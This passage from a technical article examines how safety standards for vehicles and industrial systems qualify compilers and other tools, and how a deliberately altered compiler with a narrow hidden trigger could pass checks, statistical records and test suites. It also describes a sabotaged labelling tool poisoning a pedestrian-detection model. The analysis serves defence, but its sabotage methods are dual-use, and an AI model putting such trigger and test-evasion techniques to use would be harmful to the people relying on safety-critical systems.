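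This is good evidence that the checker was running and could recognise violations. A compromised checker could still report all the planted failures and ignore a real one, as long as the attacker could tell which were planted. The researchers also limited the number of people who used the tool, in order to reduce mistakes. This also happens to reduce the number of people who could tamper with it.

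**Development in accordance with a safety standard** is potentially the most demanding method, but according to a footnote to the tables, no safety standard fully applies to the development of tools. The developer may select a relevant subset of requirements from a standard such as ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or DO-178. At best, this gives the same protection as the stricter aviation levels, which do not protect against an attack that exists only in the compiler's executable.

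Many teams buy a tool that already has a certificate. TÜV SÜD bases its certificates on an assessment of the development process, validation of the main uses and, where applicable, confidence from use. Each certificate covers particular versions, and the customer has to follow the manual and evaluate any use that the manual does not list. A customer who identifies the certified version only by its number cannot tell it from an altered file with the same number. With a cryptographic checksum from the certifier, the customer could detect changes made after the certifier examined the file, but not earlier ones.

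### When tools check each other

Quadros says that qualifying a compiler can take several person-years, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes qualification as one of the most significant and least discussed costs of certification. Teams therefore have a strong incentive to add checks until a tool reaches TCL1.

Slotosch and colleagues evaluated 37 tools that an automotive project used to develop low-level software. The tools had 136 uses in total. With the checks already in place, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. Adding more checks brought 10 of those down to TCL1 and left one at TCL2. Most of the added checks took little effort. In one, the compiler's commands are logged and a person checks that the options are correct. The evaluation took an average of two days per tool, whereas the researchers assumed that qualifying a tool would take at least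 ten.

As in aviation, replacing tool qualification with tests of the product does not necessarily weaken security. But the checks are often done by other tools, so each tool's rating depends on the others not being malicious.

Slotosch and colleagues give the example of a test automation tool that writes a test program, which calls the product's functions and compares the results with reference values. The same compiler translates both the product and the test program. If it mistranslates only the product, the comparison will probably reveal the fault. If it also mistranslates the test program, the comparison may be wrong and can miss the fault. An accidental bug is unlikely to damage both programs in ways that hide the fault, but someone who has altered the compiler can do this deliberately.

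One remedy is redundancy, meaning a second, independently developed tool for the same job. ZVEI accepts TD1 for a code generator if the team runs another generator and compares the results, because "Equal failure of both tools is unlikely". *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites researchers who found 11 new bugs by comparing several ways of generating code from Simulink, a widely used modelling tool.

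The argument for redundancy depends on the two tools failing independently. In an illustrative case, each tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a particular error, so the chance that both make it is 1 in 1,000,000 if the errors are independent. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder controls the build server running both tools and would alter both to produce that error, a matching failure becomes about 100 times more likely. The probability of a matching failure cannot be lower than the probability of a cause that produces it in both tools.

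Slotosch and colleagues warn about common causes, giving the example of two compilers that contain the same commercial parser, the component that reads the source code. A team can avoid this by choosing compilers that have no parts in common. But those compilers can still be on the same server, under the same administrator's password. An intruder may not even need to alter both, since altering the program that compares their results would be enough.

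The TD scale does not reflect whether a check depends on the tool being checked, as ZVEI's ratings for a configuration management tool show. Such a tool stores and retrieves versions of files. To detect retrieval of the wrong version, the team compares the file's checksum with an external database. To detect a corrupted file, it compares the checksum with a database inside the tool. ZVEI rates both measures TD1, which is reasonable for accidents because a damaged file is very unlikely to match its old checksum. But an intruder who controls the tool can change the file and the internal checksum together. The external database would still hold the correct value unless the intruder controlled that too.

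Separating the checks would therefore help more than adding more of them. A team could compile the test program on another machine with another compiler, keep the reference checksums under a different administrator, and run the tests on hardware that the build server cannot reach. Clause 11 allows all of these measures, but a team can get the same TD1 rating without them.

### The third edition and tools for developing AI

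The 2018 edition remains in force while ISO prepares a third. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) is the draft of the part that contains the tool rules. National standards bodies are voting on it in a 12-week ballot that opened on 14 October 2026 and will run into January 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the third edition would be published in 2027, which still looks plausible.

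The draft's scope still includes hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" and confidence in the use of software tools. The second edition had already added references to cybersecurity, which has a separate standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434. Some projects now use ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 together. Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description*, from an open-source project for automotive software, lists both as sources for its tool management, but the TCL determines whether a tool needs further qualification. A compromised compiler rated TD1 would need no qualification under that process.

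The method is also spreading to new kinds of tool. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, calls for confidence in the software used to develop AI models, including model-building frameworks and tools for labelling training data. *Tool Management for Compliance*, an article by the automotive consultancy Model Engineering Solutions, describes clause 11 as a suitable approach. A tool that labels pedestrians in photographs would be TI2, since wrong labels can teach the model to overlook people. A team might claim TD1 because it tests the trained model on photographs kept out of training. But if the same tool labelled those photographs, and somebody had altered it to leave out pedestrians in a certain type of clothing, the model's omissions would match the test labels and the test would not detect them.

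## Industrial systems: IEC 61508 and the record of failure-free use

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they produce, so a compiler stays in the strictest class however thoroughly the team tests its output. The standard accepts a history of successful use as evidence for a compiler. One of its annexes covers the statistics of failure-free operation, so engineers can calculate how strong the evidence from a clean record is against both ordinary bugs and sabotage.

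The standard gives every safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 means between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out as odd that software inherits the SIL of the function it helps to carry out, but nobody has to demonstrate that the software achieves the corresponding reliability. Instead, the standard recommends development methods for each level. Its rules for tools are in clause 7.4.4 of Part 3, which covers software.

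### Tool classes T1, T2 and T3

The clause covers "off-line support tools", which help people develop the software but can't directly influence the safety system while it runs. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), an industry group's guide for developers and assessors, reproduces the definitions of the three classes:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. Examples are a text editor, a requirements tool that doesn't generate code, and a configuration control tool.
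- **T2** tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the executable code. Examples are a static analyser and a tool that measures test coverage.
- **T3** tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code. The standard's main example is an optimising compiler, for which the relationship between source and object code is not obvious.

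The guide also ranks tools within T3, treating a compiler as more critical than a source code generator. It warns about run-time libraries, the ready-made routines that many compilers copy into the finished program. These routines run in the plant, so the team has to treat them as part of the safety-related software.

The class depends on the type of tool. EL-Sayed criticises this approach because a T1 tool needs no qualification or risk analysis, even if its errors could affect safety, and because the qualification requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not scale with the SIL. A compiler for a SIL 1 alarm therefore has to meet much the same requirements as one for a SIL 3 shutdown system.

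The T1 class is a weak point if someone sabotages the tools. Suppose an attacker alters the configuration control tool so that reviewers who open the file containing `limit_pressure` see a limit of 80 bar, while the compiler receives a copy with 95 bar. An unaltered compiler then produces a dangerous program. ISO 26262 would at least lead the team to consider what happens if such a tool retrieves the wrong version, a failure that ZVEI's guideline for car makers covers. Under IEC 61508, the team classes the tool as T1 and analyses it no further.

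### What clause 7.4.4 requires

The team has to justify its choice of tools, and every T2 and T3 tool needs documentation that defines its behaviour and any restrictions on its use. The team then assesses how much it relies on each of these tools and how the tool could fail and affect the executable software. It chooses a countermeasure for each failure. The 61508 Association suggests avoiding known bugs, using only some of the tool's functions, checking its output, or using a second, different tool for the same job.

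Checking the output or compiling with a second tool could reveal the altered compiler, although predictable tests and shared servers can weaken these checks, as they can for aircraft and cars.

A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. This evidence can combine validation with a history of successful use in similar environments and for similar applications. If the history belongs to an earlier version, the team has to rely more on validation. The validation records must identify the version of the tool and its manual, the functions tested, the test cases and the results.

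The guide recommends choosing test cases that resemble the project's own code. If the application uses many pointers, for example, the team could test the compiler on automatically generated programs full of pointers. This is a good way to find the bugs most likely to affect the project, but it would miss a trigger tied to one function unless the generator happened to produce that function.

Certified tools are rare, according to the guide, so teams often depend on a tool's history. The argument from history can be brief. EL-Sayed's sample compliance table for a SIL 2 product describes the compiler as "highly regarded in the industry" and used successfully by the developers on many projects, but gives no number of projects, hours or failures.

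The guide is much stricter about existing software that a team wants to build into the product and justify by its past operation, a claim known as "proven in use". The supplier needs auditable records of how many copies are running, and blocks of untraceable licences don't count because nobody can show that anyone used them. There must also be a database of faults, with a justified estimate of how many went unreported by users.

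Clause 7.4.4 also covers changes. A checklist from the 61508 Association (2016) tells assessors to confirm that the team qualifies every new version of a tool. Evidence from the previous version can count if the new one is unlikely to contain new faults, but the checklist warns that nobody can assume this of a complex tool such as a compiler. One suggested test is to rebuild an earlier release of the application with the new compiler, rerun all its tests and compare the results with the old ones. If an update contained the sabotage, this test would run the altered compiler on the real `limit_pressure`. A test at 81 bar would then catch the crude version that writes 95, but not the version that opens the valve above 95 bar or at exactly 81.

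The clause also provides for measures that control failures of the finished system caused by faults in a tool. In the example plant, this could be a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 85 bar. The valve contains no software, so it limits the pressure whatever code the compiler produced. Such a device protects against both accidental errors and sabotage, but many software functions have no mechanical equivalent.

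### The scheme drafted for the third edition

IEC (2010) published the second edition in April 2010, and it is still in force. The third edition, which covers tools in a mandatory Annex H, has reached its last formal stage. IEC put a committee draft to a vote in February 2025 and registered the final text on 1 June 2026. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists Part 3 as in development, under the number IEC 61508-3:2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

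EL-Sayed described the drafted scheme in November 2024, and details may have changed since. The scheme resembles the automotive method. The team first assigns a tool impact class (TIC). TIC3 is for tools that transform or generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 is for tools that can fail to detect errors. TIC1 is for tools whose errors have a negligible effect compared with human errors, and these tools need no qualification.

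The team also rates the functional safety impact (FSI) from 1 to 4 and determines where someone would detect the tool's errors. TD1 means on the tool's direct input or output, TD2 means on data derived from them, and TD3 means that neither applies. These ratings give a minimum level, called TUS (tool usage for safety), which fixes the evidence needed. For a TIC3 tool such as a compiler, the levels are:

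| Functional safety impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 2 | none | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

The levels for TIC2 tools are the same or one step lower. The scheme removes two of the faults that EL-Sayed finds in the second edition, because the evidence now depends on the stakes and on how the team uses the tool.

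The drafted TD ratings have the same names as those in ISO 26262, but they depend on where a check takes place, whereas the automotive ratings express how likely it is to detect an error. A team that compares the compiler's object code with the source could claim TD1. A team that only runs the finished program would presumably claim TD2, because test results derive from the compiler's output. The better rating therefore goes to the check that is more useful against sabotage, since comparing object code with source could expose the version of `limit_pressure` with two comparisons.

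The draft also gives a history of use a limited role. It highly recommends such a history only at TUS-2 and recommends it at the other three levels. At TUS-4, the draft highly recommends evidence about the tool's internals, including its architecture and module tests with measured coverage.

### How long a clean record has to be

Software faults are systematic, but software can still be given a failure rate because its inputs introduce randomness. If a program fails on a few inputs and those inputs arrive unpredictably, its failures will be spread over time much like random events.

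Suppose, then, that a program fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). If the true rate were r or higher, a clean record of t hours would therefore occur with a probability of at most e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the engineers need a record so long that this probability is only 5%. For a general confidence level C, they set e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solve for t:

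t = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and for 99%, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. Showing that the rate is below one failure in a million hours therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence or 4.6 million at 99%. Three million hours is about 340 years for a single machine, or four months for 1,000 machines running continuously.

The 95% confidence figure means that if the program failed at a rate of one per million hours or higher, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular program is good enough also depends on what the engineers knew about it beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

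*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from the electronic component maker Analog Devices, reaches the same figures with the chi-squared distribution, which also handles records containing failures. A single failure raises the required operating time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Some engineers reject records with failures, because they think a team should fix any systematic fault and restart the count from zero.

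Annex D of Part 7 of the standard requires 30 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%, according to Analog Devices. The SIL 2 band runs from one dangerous failure in a million hours to one in 10 million. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 3 million hours for the first rate and 30 million for the second, so Annex D uses the strict end of the band. The SIL 1 figures in EL-Sayed, 3 million and 4.6 million hours, follow the same rule.

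*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the loose end of each level's range instead of the strict end, and so requires a tenth as many hours. The table below extends both rules to all four levels at 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours at the strict end (Annex D) | Hours at the loose end (Ladkin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 300,000 |
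| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 300 million |

Analog Devices suggests that the strict end may be too conservative for a function that only needs to be somewhere within the band. It also suggests that the standard may be meant to allow a component only a tenth of the permitted failures, because a component is usually just one part of a safety function. ISO 26262 has a similar table for proven-in-use claims but requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the 30 million hours to 12 million.

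Ladkin describes a typical client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than three times the hours needed at the lenient end of the range, but a third of the hours needed at the strict end.

The natural unit for a compiler is a build, meaning one complete compilation of a program, rather than an hour, because a compiler does one job at a time. The equivalent calculation treats each build as a separate trial and starts from the probability of n successes in a row, (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of failure on each trial. Setting this equal to 5% gives an n of about 3/p, so a thousand builds without a failure support a failure probability below about 3 in 1,000.

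This figure can't be compared with a SIL either. The SIL limits how often the safety function fails in the plant, whereas p describes how often the compiler produces a bad program. One bad build can go into hundreds of plants and fail in each of them every time the pressure reaches 90 bar.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood think it generally won't work to "put in the numbers" from operating records and read off a SIL, as they report many developers want to do. They cite two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, as finding that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish confidence in safety software. The 61508 Association's guide is more favourable and advises using confidence-in-use arguments for SIL 3 wherever possible.

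**Future use has to match past use.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must have the same distribution in the new application as in the record, and that a "similar" distribution isn't good enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. A specific combination of inputs, known to the developer but perhaps not to the customer, triggers this mode. The operating record contains no such episodes because the developer did not consider them part of normal use. If that combination occurs in the customer's plant, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

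The maintenance mode has a legitimate purpose, but statistically it behaves exactly like a trigger. Ladkin and Littlewood note that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the critical function disabled almost continually, but they leave the security question aside.

Operating systems have a more general problem with this condition. Anything that happens between start-up and shutdown can affect what the system does, so Ladkin treats the whole sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown as a single input. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The record covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the customer would have to show that the new application will draw on the same part. Ladkin calls it a mystery how anyone could show this, yet Annex D describes the approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

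A compiler's input is a whole program, and normally nobody has compiled the customer's program before. A record of failure-free use can still be informative if new programs are made of the same kinds of loops, comparisons and function calls as old ones. Relying on that similarity is reasonable, though imperfect, when nobody has tampered with the compiler. But an attacker can make the compiler's output depend on whatever distinguishes the customer's program from earlier ones.

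**The trials must be independent, with a constant probability of failure.** Ladkin and Littlewood find that protection systems in some nuclear power plants meet these conditions, because the software returns to the same initial state after each use. Most compilers also start afresh for each file, so in this respect they suit the calculation better than operating systems do. But repeated builds are not always independent trials. A company that rebuilds almost the same program every night for three years has about 1,000 builds but has effectively tested the compiler on only one program. If 1,000 companies do this, they have a million builds but perhaps closer to 1,000 independent trials. The bound on the failure probability then rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000.

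**Someone has to notice and report every failure.** Analog Devices lists many reasons why this doesn't happen. Backup components can hide failures, users don't bother to report minor ones, and people are used to software glitches that disappear when they restart the machine. If users report only one failure in 10, a record of 3 million hours without a report shows only that failures are rarer than one in 100,000 hours.

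Compiler failures are especially easy to miss. A build usually counts as successful if the compiler finishes without an error message, but a miscompilation doesn't produce one. The program misbehaves later, possibly at another company, and an engineer has to trace the problem through the program's own code to the compiler. A record of a million successful builds may therefore mean only that the compiler didn't crash.

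Unknown influences can also make a record of failure-free use unreliable. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A compiler can likewise depend on things its users don't think to record, such as the date, the name of the computer or the language setting, and an attacker could use any of these to trigger malicious behaviour.

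### A million clean builds and one target

Suppose, generously, that a compiler meets all these conditions except the one requiring future use to match past use. Its customers have completed a million independent builds, and somebody has checked the object code from each one and found it correct. The calculation gives 95% confidence that the average probability of failure per build is below about 3 in a million.

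But the compiler is the compromised one, which writes 95 instead of 80 whenever it processes `limit_pressure`. Suppose only one build in 10 million worldwide contains this function. The average probability of failure is then one in 10 million, 30 times smaller than the bound, so the statistical claim is true. However, the compiler fails on every build at the plant whose software contains `limit_pressure`.

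The formalism in Ladkin and Littlewood explains how both can be true. For a program whose output depends only on its input, they define a function that equals 1 if the output for a given input is correct and 0 otherwise. Each input therefore either always works or always fails, and a failure probability of 3 in a million comes entirely from how often the various inputs occur. A bound on this average limits the share of builds that fail, but not the risk for a particular build.

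The same is true of an accidental bug, which also affects some programs every time and others never. The average is still useful for accidental bugs, because a plant's engineers have no reason to think their program is more likely than anyone else's to contain the unlucky combination. They can regard themselves as a random member of the population. The average is no guide to the risk of someone an attacker has singled out, because that person was not picked at random.

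The clean record is strong evidence against an accidental bug that affects one build in 100,000, but weak evidence against the compromised compiler. With the accidental bug, a million independent builds would all succeed with a probability of only e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The compromised compiler fails on one build in 10 million, so a million builds would all succeed with a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%. An uncompromised compiler would always produce the same record, so the record hardly distinguishes between the two compilers. An engineer who initially put the chance of this sabotage at 1 in 10,000 should now put it at about 1 in 11,000.

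A longer record forces the attacker to be more careful. A billion independent builds would almost certainly include some that contained `limit_pressure`, and would reveal the fault if somebody checked each one. But the attacker can make the trigger depend on something found only in the target's project, such as the company's name in a comment or an unusual combination of functions. Other customers' builds then can't set it off, however many there are.

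The target's own builds would trigger the malicious behaviour every time. If the plant's engineers have built their software 500 times, the tool has failed 500 times, but the record lists every build as a success unless someone has compared the object code with the source or tested the right pressure. The value of a history of use as evidence therefore depends on how well the users checked the results.

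### When more users help

Defenders of widely used tools can reply that having many users lengthens the record and also gives more people the chance to notice something odd. Analog Devices makes the related point that designing any component into 10 applications amounts to validation by 10 teams, with a greater variety of inputs.

This is a good argument if the trigger is broad. Suppose a compiler has 100,000 customers and sabotages any function with "pressure" in its name that compares a sensor reading with a limit. Perhaps one customer in 1,000 has such a function, or 100 in all. If each has only a 5% chance of tracing the problem to the compiler and reporting it, the probability that nobody does so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the attack will almost certainly be discovered.

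If the attacker targets a single customer, the chance of a report falls to 5%. The other 99,999 customers never encounter the fault, so they cannot report it, and adding more unaffected customers would not raise the chance. Other users therefore provide less protection as the attack becomes more narrowly targeted.

If the trigger is a date, every customer's record stays clean until that day. Many people may then notice the problem at once, which would help identify the compiler as the cause, but too late to prevent the first plant failures.

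Users can also discover sabotage without setting off the trigger, by examining the tool itself. The name `limit_pressure` does not belong in a compiler, and an engineer or security researcher who disassembled the executable might find it there, unless the attacker had disguised it. An alteration might also have side effects, such as slower compilation or unexpected network traffic. Any customer with the altered file could find these clues, even if their own programs compile correctly, so here the tool's popularity does help protect the target.

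An attacker can avoid such scrutiny by giving the altered compiler only to the target, for example by intercepting one download. The plant's engineers can test for this by comparing their copy's checksum with those of other customers' copies. A match would mean that anything other customers discover about their copies also applies to the plant's.

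## Compiler test suites against bugs and against hidden triggers

When a compiler has a clean operating record, usually nobody has examined the object code it produced. A validation suite provides better evidence because its developers have worked out the correct result of every test program in advance, so a wrong translation shows up as a failed test. But the suite is also only a sample of programs, and an attacker can find out which programs it contains.

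### How a suite is built

Electronic Design's *Testing the Software Tools Behind Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2024), an article by the chief technology officer of the test-suite vendor Solid Sands, describes how the company builds SuperGuard, its test suite for the C and C++ standard libraries. The developers start with the ISO language definition and break it into separate requirements. For each requirement, they write a test specification, which explains how to verify it, and then the tests themselves. Anyone who sees a failed test can trace it to the requirement that the library violates.

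A compiler test suite contains positive and negative tests. A positive test is a valid program, such as one that compares 81 with 80 and should print "greater". The compiler has to accept it, and the compiled program has to print the right answer. A negative test breaks a rule of the language, for instance by using an undeclared variable, and the compiler passes only if it rejects the program. The Rust Project writes each test for its compiler as a source file, with comments that specify how the test software should run it and whether it should succeed or fail, either during compilation or when the program runs.

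The results hold only for the settings the testers used. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, another Solid Sands executive, warned in 2026 that a compiler update or a change in optimisation options can introduce errors even when the application's source code stays the same. This is why ISO 26262 requires validation in the user's own configuration.

Large compilers fail some tests, and qualification doesn't require them to be free of errors. Van der Zwaan describes the aim as knowing and managing the compiler's limitations, with the help of a safety manual. Arm (2024) publishes a 155-page list of known safety-related defects in two releases of a C and C++ compiler package that it sells for safety work. The list contains 83 translation faults in the qualified components, 58 of them in the compiler. A separate category covers missing diagnostics, which negative tests are designed to detect. Each entry lists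 the conditions that must all hold for the defect to appear, so users can avoid it by checking in their source and options that at least one condition doesn't hold.

Ferrocene, a Rust compiler from Ferrous Systems, is a qualified compiler with a public test suite. According to Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!*, TÜV SÜD has qualified it for ISO 26262 up to ASIL D and for IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. Florian, in *Qualifying Rust without forking*, describes it as the unmodified Rust compiler tested on more platforms, and says every build goes through the full qualification tests. Qualification covers named combinations of platform and options. The 26.05.0 release, for example, added one processor-specific option for each of two platforms.

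Preparing for qualification also led Ferrous Systems to improve the test software. The company began recording which tests had run, and made the software report an error when a test contains an invalid instruction to skip it. Without such measures, a suite can appear to pass because some of its tests never ran.

Ferrous Systems also had to assemble a specification of Rust from existing documentation. If the specification and the compiler differ, the Ferrocene developers treat the specification as wrong and update it. This makes sense for a document that describes an existing language, and they would presumably still recognise an obvious miscompilation as a bug. But a specification that is updated to match the compiler is a less independent basis for testing it than the ISO standard is for C compilers.

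### Bugs that the suites miss

Random testing has shown how much a fixed test suite can miss. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output, a checksum of the program's variables. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong, so the researchers didn't have to work out the correct output beforehand.

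However, compilers may legitimately disagree about some programs. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose between several options. Csmith analyses each program while writing it and discards any fragment that could make the result ambiguous. It also adds run-time checks, for example to keep arithmetic from overflowing.

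Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a random program generator, to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which they reported to the developers of 11 compilers, at an estimated cost of less than $1,000 per bug. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, and several were routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. The researchers concluded that fixed test suites were inadequate for quality control. Commercial suites mainly checked conformance to the C standard, whereas Csmith produced unusual combinations of ordinary features, which tested the optimiser more heavily. At the time, Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which many control programs use.

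One of the bugs involved a comparison about as simple as the one in `limit_pressure`. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a function at every optimisation level, so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Ubuntu's copy contained many patches, and the official version it was based on did not have the bug. Validating the official version would therefore not have revealed the bug in Ubuntu's copy.

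The researchers also compiled a million random programs with successive versions of GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler. LLVM's rate of wrong code ranged from 7.5% to 0.0002%, or 2 in a million, depending on the version. CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have mathematically proved most of its translation steps correct, did better still. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of earlier versions, but no wrong code in the early 2011 development version after about six years of processor time.

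A test suite based on the language definition should also pass any translation that the definition permits. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, studies security bugs that compilers introduce while translating correctly, because the programmer relied on something the language doesn't guarantee. GCC introduced such a bug when it deleted the null-pointer check from the Linux kernel, and a conformance test would have passed that translation.

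### How much the missed bugs matter

Csmith's programs look unlike anything a person would write, so compiler developers sometimes doubted that the bugs it found mattered. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, investigated this doubt using 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing had found 27, users 10, and a formal verification tool 8. For each bug, the researchers built 309 software packages, totalling more than 10 million lines of code, with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They then compared the object code and, where it differed, ran the packages' own tests.

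Of the 27 bugs found by random testing, 12 changed the object code of at least one package, usually in a tiny fraction of its functions. Only one test in one package failed as a result. A further experiment with the database SQLite produced a second failure, because the compiler had mistranslated the test software rather than the database. The 18 bugs found in other ways caused one failure in total, so bugs from random testing seem to matter at least as much as those that users report.

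The small number of failures is partly due to the limits of the packages' tests, and 13% of the test runs could not go ahead because the test software crashed. But the researchers also examined a sample of the changed functions by hand and found that most of the changes were harmless or would matter only in very unusual circumstances. Accidental miscompilation is therefore a small risk for most programs. Marcozzi and colleagues still consider intensive random testing of the compiler a fundamental requirement for safety-critical software, where a single bug can kill people.

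### The arithmetic of a trigger

Random testing works well on accidental bugs because even rare ones affect enough programs to show up in a large random sample. At the lowest error rate that Yang and colleagues measured for LLVM, 2 in a million, a million independent test programs have an 86% chance of exposing at least one error.

An attacker can make the share far smaller. Suppose the compromised compiler calculates a 64-bit number from the text of each function it reads, and writes 95 instead of 80 only if the number equals one that the attacker stored in advance, the number for `limit_pressure`. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. If each test produces one of these values at random, the probability that n tests hit the stored one is

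1 − (1 − 1/2^64)^n ≈ n / 2^64

as long as n is much smaller than 2^64. For a million tests this comes to about 5 in 100 trillion. The table compares triggers of different sizes.

| Size of the value | Chance that a million tests hit it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | more than 99.9999% | 200,000 |
| 32 bits | about 1 in 4,300 | 13 billion |
| 64 bits | about 5 in 100 trillion | 55 billion billion |

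At a million tests per second, reaching the last figure would take about 1.75 million years. More computers hardly help, because running a thousand times as many tests offsets only about 10 extra bits in the trigger, which the attacker can add with almost no effort.

The calculation overstates the tests' chance of finding the trigger, because it assumes that they spread evenly over all possible values. A generator that names its functions by number will never write one called `limit_pressure`. Storing a number instead of the name also hides the target from someone who searches the compiler's executable for suspicious names. An analyst who noticed the comparison could still compute the corresponding number for every function name in the plant's software and look for a match.

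Only compiling the plant's own software is certain to set off this trigger. Engineers with a limited budget will therefore learn more about this attack by examining the object code of `limit_pressure` than by running another million general tests.

### Rehearsing the tests

An attacker who can buy the suite or find it in public doesn't need to rely on these odds. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene* states that the source code and the full qualification documents are open source. Gilcher and Bovensiepen (2024) say that Ferrocene keeps the main Rust compiler's test suite and only adds to it. Once an attacker has adjusted the trigger to avoid these tests, the altered compiler is as certain to pass as an unaltered one, so a pass is no evidence against this attack.

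The attacker can also program the compiler to recognise the tests. Rust's test source files contain comments that direct the test software, and the compiler reads these files too. An altered compiler could translate files with such comments correctly and misbehave on others. It would then pass the whole suite even with a broad trigger, although other tests and users would probably expose it.

Unpublished tests or new random programs would catch a compiler that works correctly only on the published tests, but they are no more likely than those tests to activate a 64-bit trigger.

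There is also a good case for publishing the tests. Urribarri proposed in 2025 that companies with LLVM-based compilers share test suites and documentation, because many vendors now qualify their versions privately and at great expense, repeating much of the same work. Public tests also help against cruder sabotage, because any customer can run them on the copy they downloaded, which would include any changes made after the vendor finished testing. A customer who adds a few private tests gets most of the benefit of both approaches.

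### Coverage of the compiler's source

Measuring how much of a compiler the tests run seems like a way to find hidden code. openSUSE's *LCOV* (2026) reports that tests of GCC ran 2,078 of 2,770 lines (75%) in the directory that holds some of the error checks for GCC's own Rust compiler.

The 2,770 lines are source code, so they don't include an attack that exists only in the compiler's executable, as in Thompson's demonstration. The tests could reach 100% coverage without running it. Coverage is also normally measured on a build with counters added, not on the executable that customers receive.

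Code coverage is a weak guide even to accidental bugs. Yang and colleagues found that GCC's own test suite ran 75.1% of the compiler's lines. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this only to 75.6%, even though Csmith found bugs that the suite had missed. Many of these bugs depended on an unusual combination of steps that the suite had probably tested separately.

Testers could instead record which machine instructions run in the delivered executable. This record would cover the attacker's code but would not by itself reveal it. The figures from Yang and colleagues imply that GCC's suite did not run about 80,000 lines of source, and a few malicious instructions would be hard to pick out among the machine code compiled from those lines. Comparing the customer's build with the vendor's tests, as Texas Instruments does, narrows the search to the code the customer relies on.

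### What a suite demands of an attacker

Test suites work best against common faults, including the mistakes of careless attackers. Altering a large compiler without causing side effects takes skill. If an attacker makes the compiler write 95 wherever a program compares a number with 80, a test that happens to use 80 as a limit will probably fail. If a side effect makes the compiler miscompile one program in 10,000, a suite of 30,000 independent tests has a 95% chance of detecting it.

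To pass the test suite, the attacker has to confine the damage to a narrow trigger, which requires knowing something about the target. An intruder who has never seen the plant's software cannot calculate the number for `limit_pressure` and would have to guess at a broader condition, which other customers are more likely to discover.

A narrow trigger is also fragile. If it depends on the exact text of the function, changing even a comment disables the attack. The attacker can use a more stable trigger, such as the function's name alone, but a name is easier to guess and more likely to appear in someone else's program.

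### A backdoor that uses an ordinary bug

An attacker can also exploit a compiler without altering it. In *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* (2015), Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr used a bug in a 2013 version of LLVM that somebody else had found by random testing and reported publicly. They wrote a small change to sudo, a Unix program that lets approved users act as the system's administrator. The change looked like an adjustment to the debugging messages, and they used a formal verification tool to prove that the old and new source code were equivalent.

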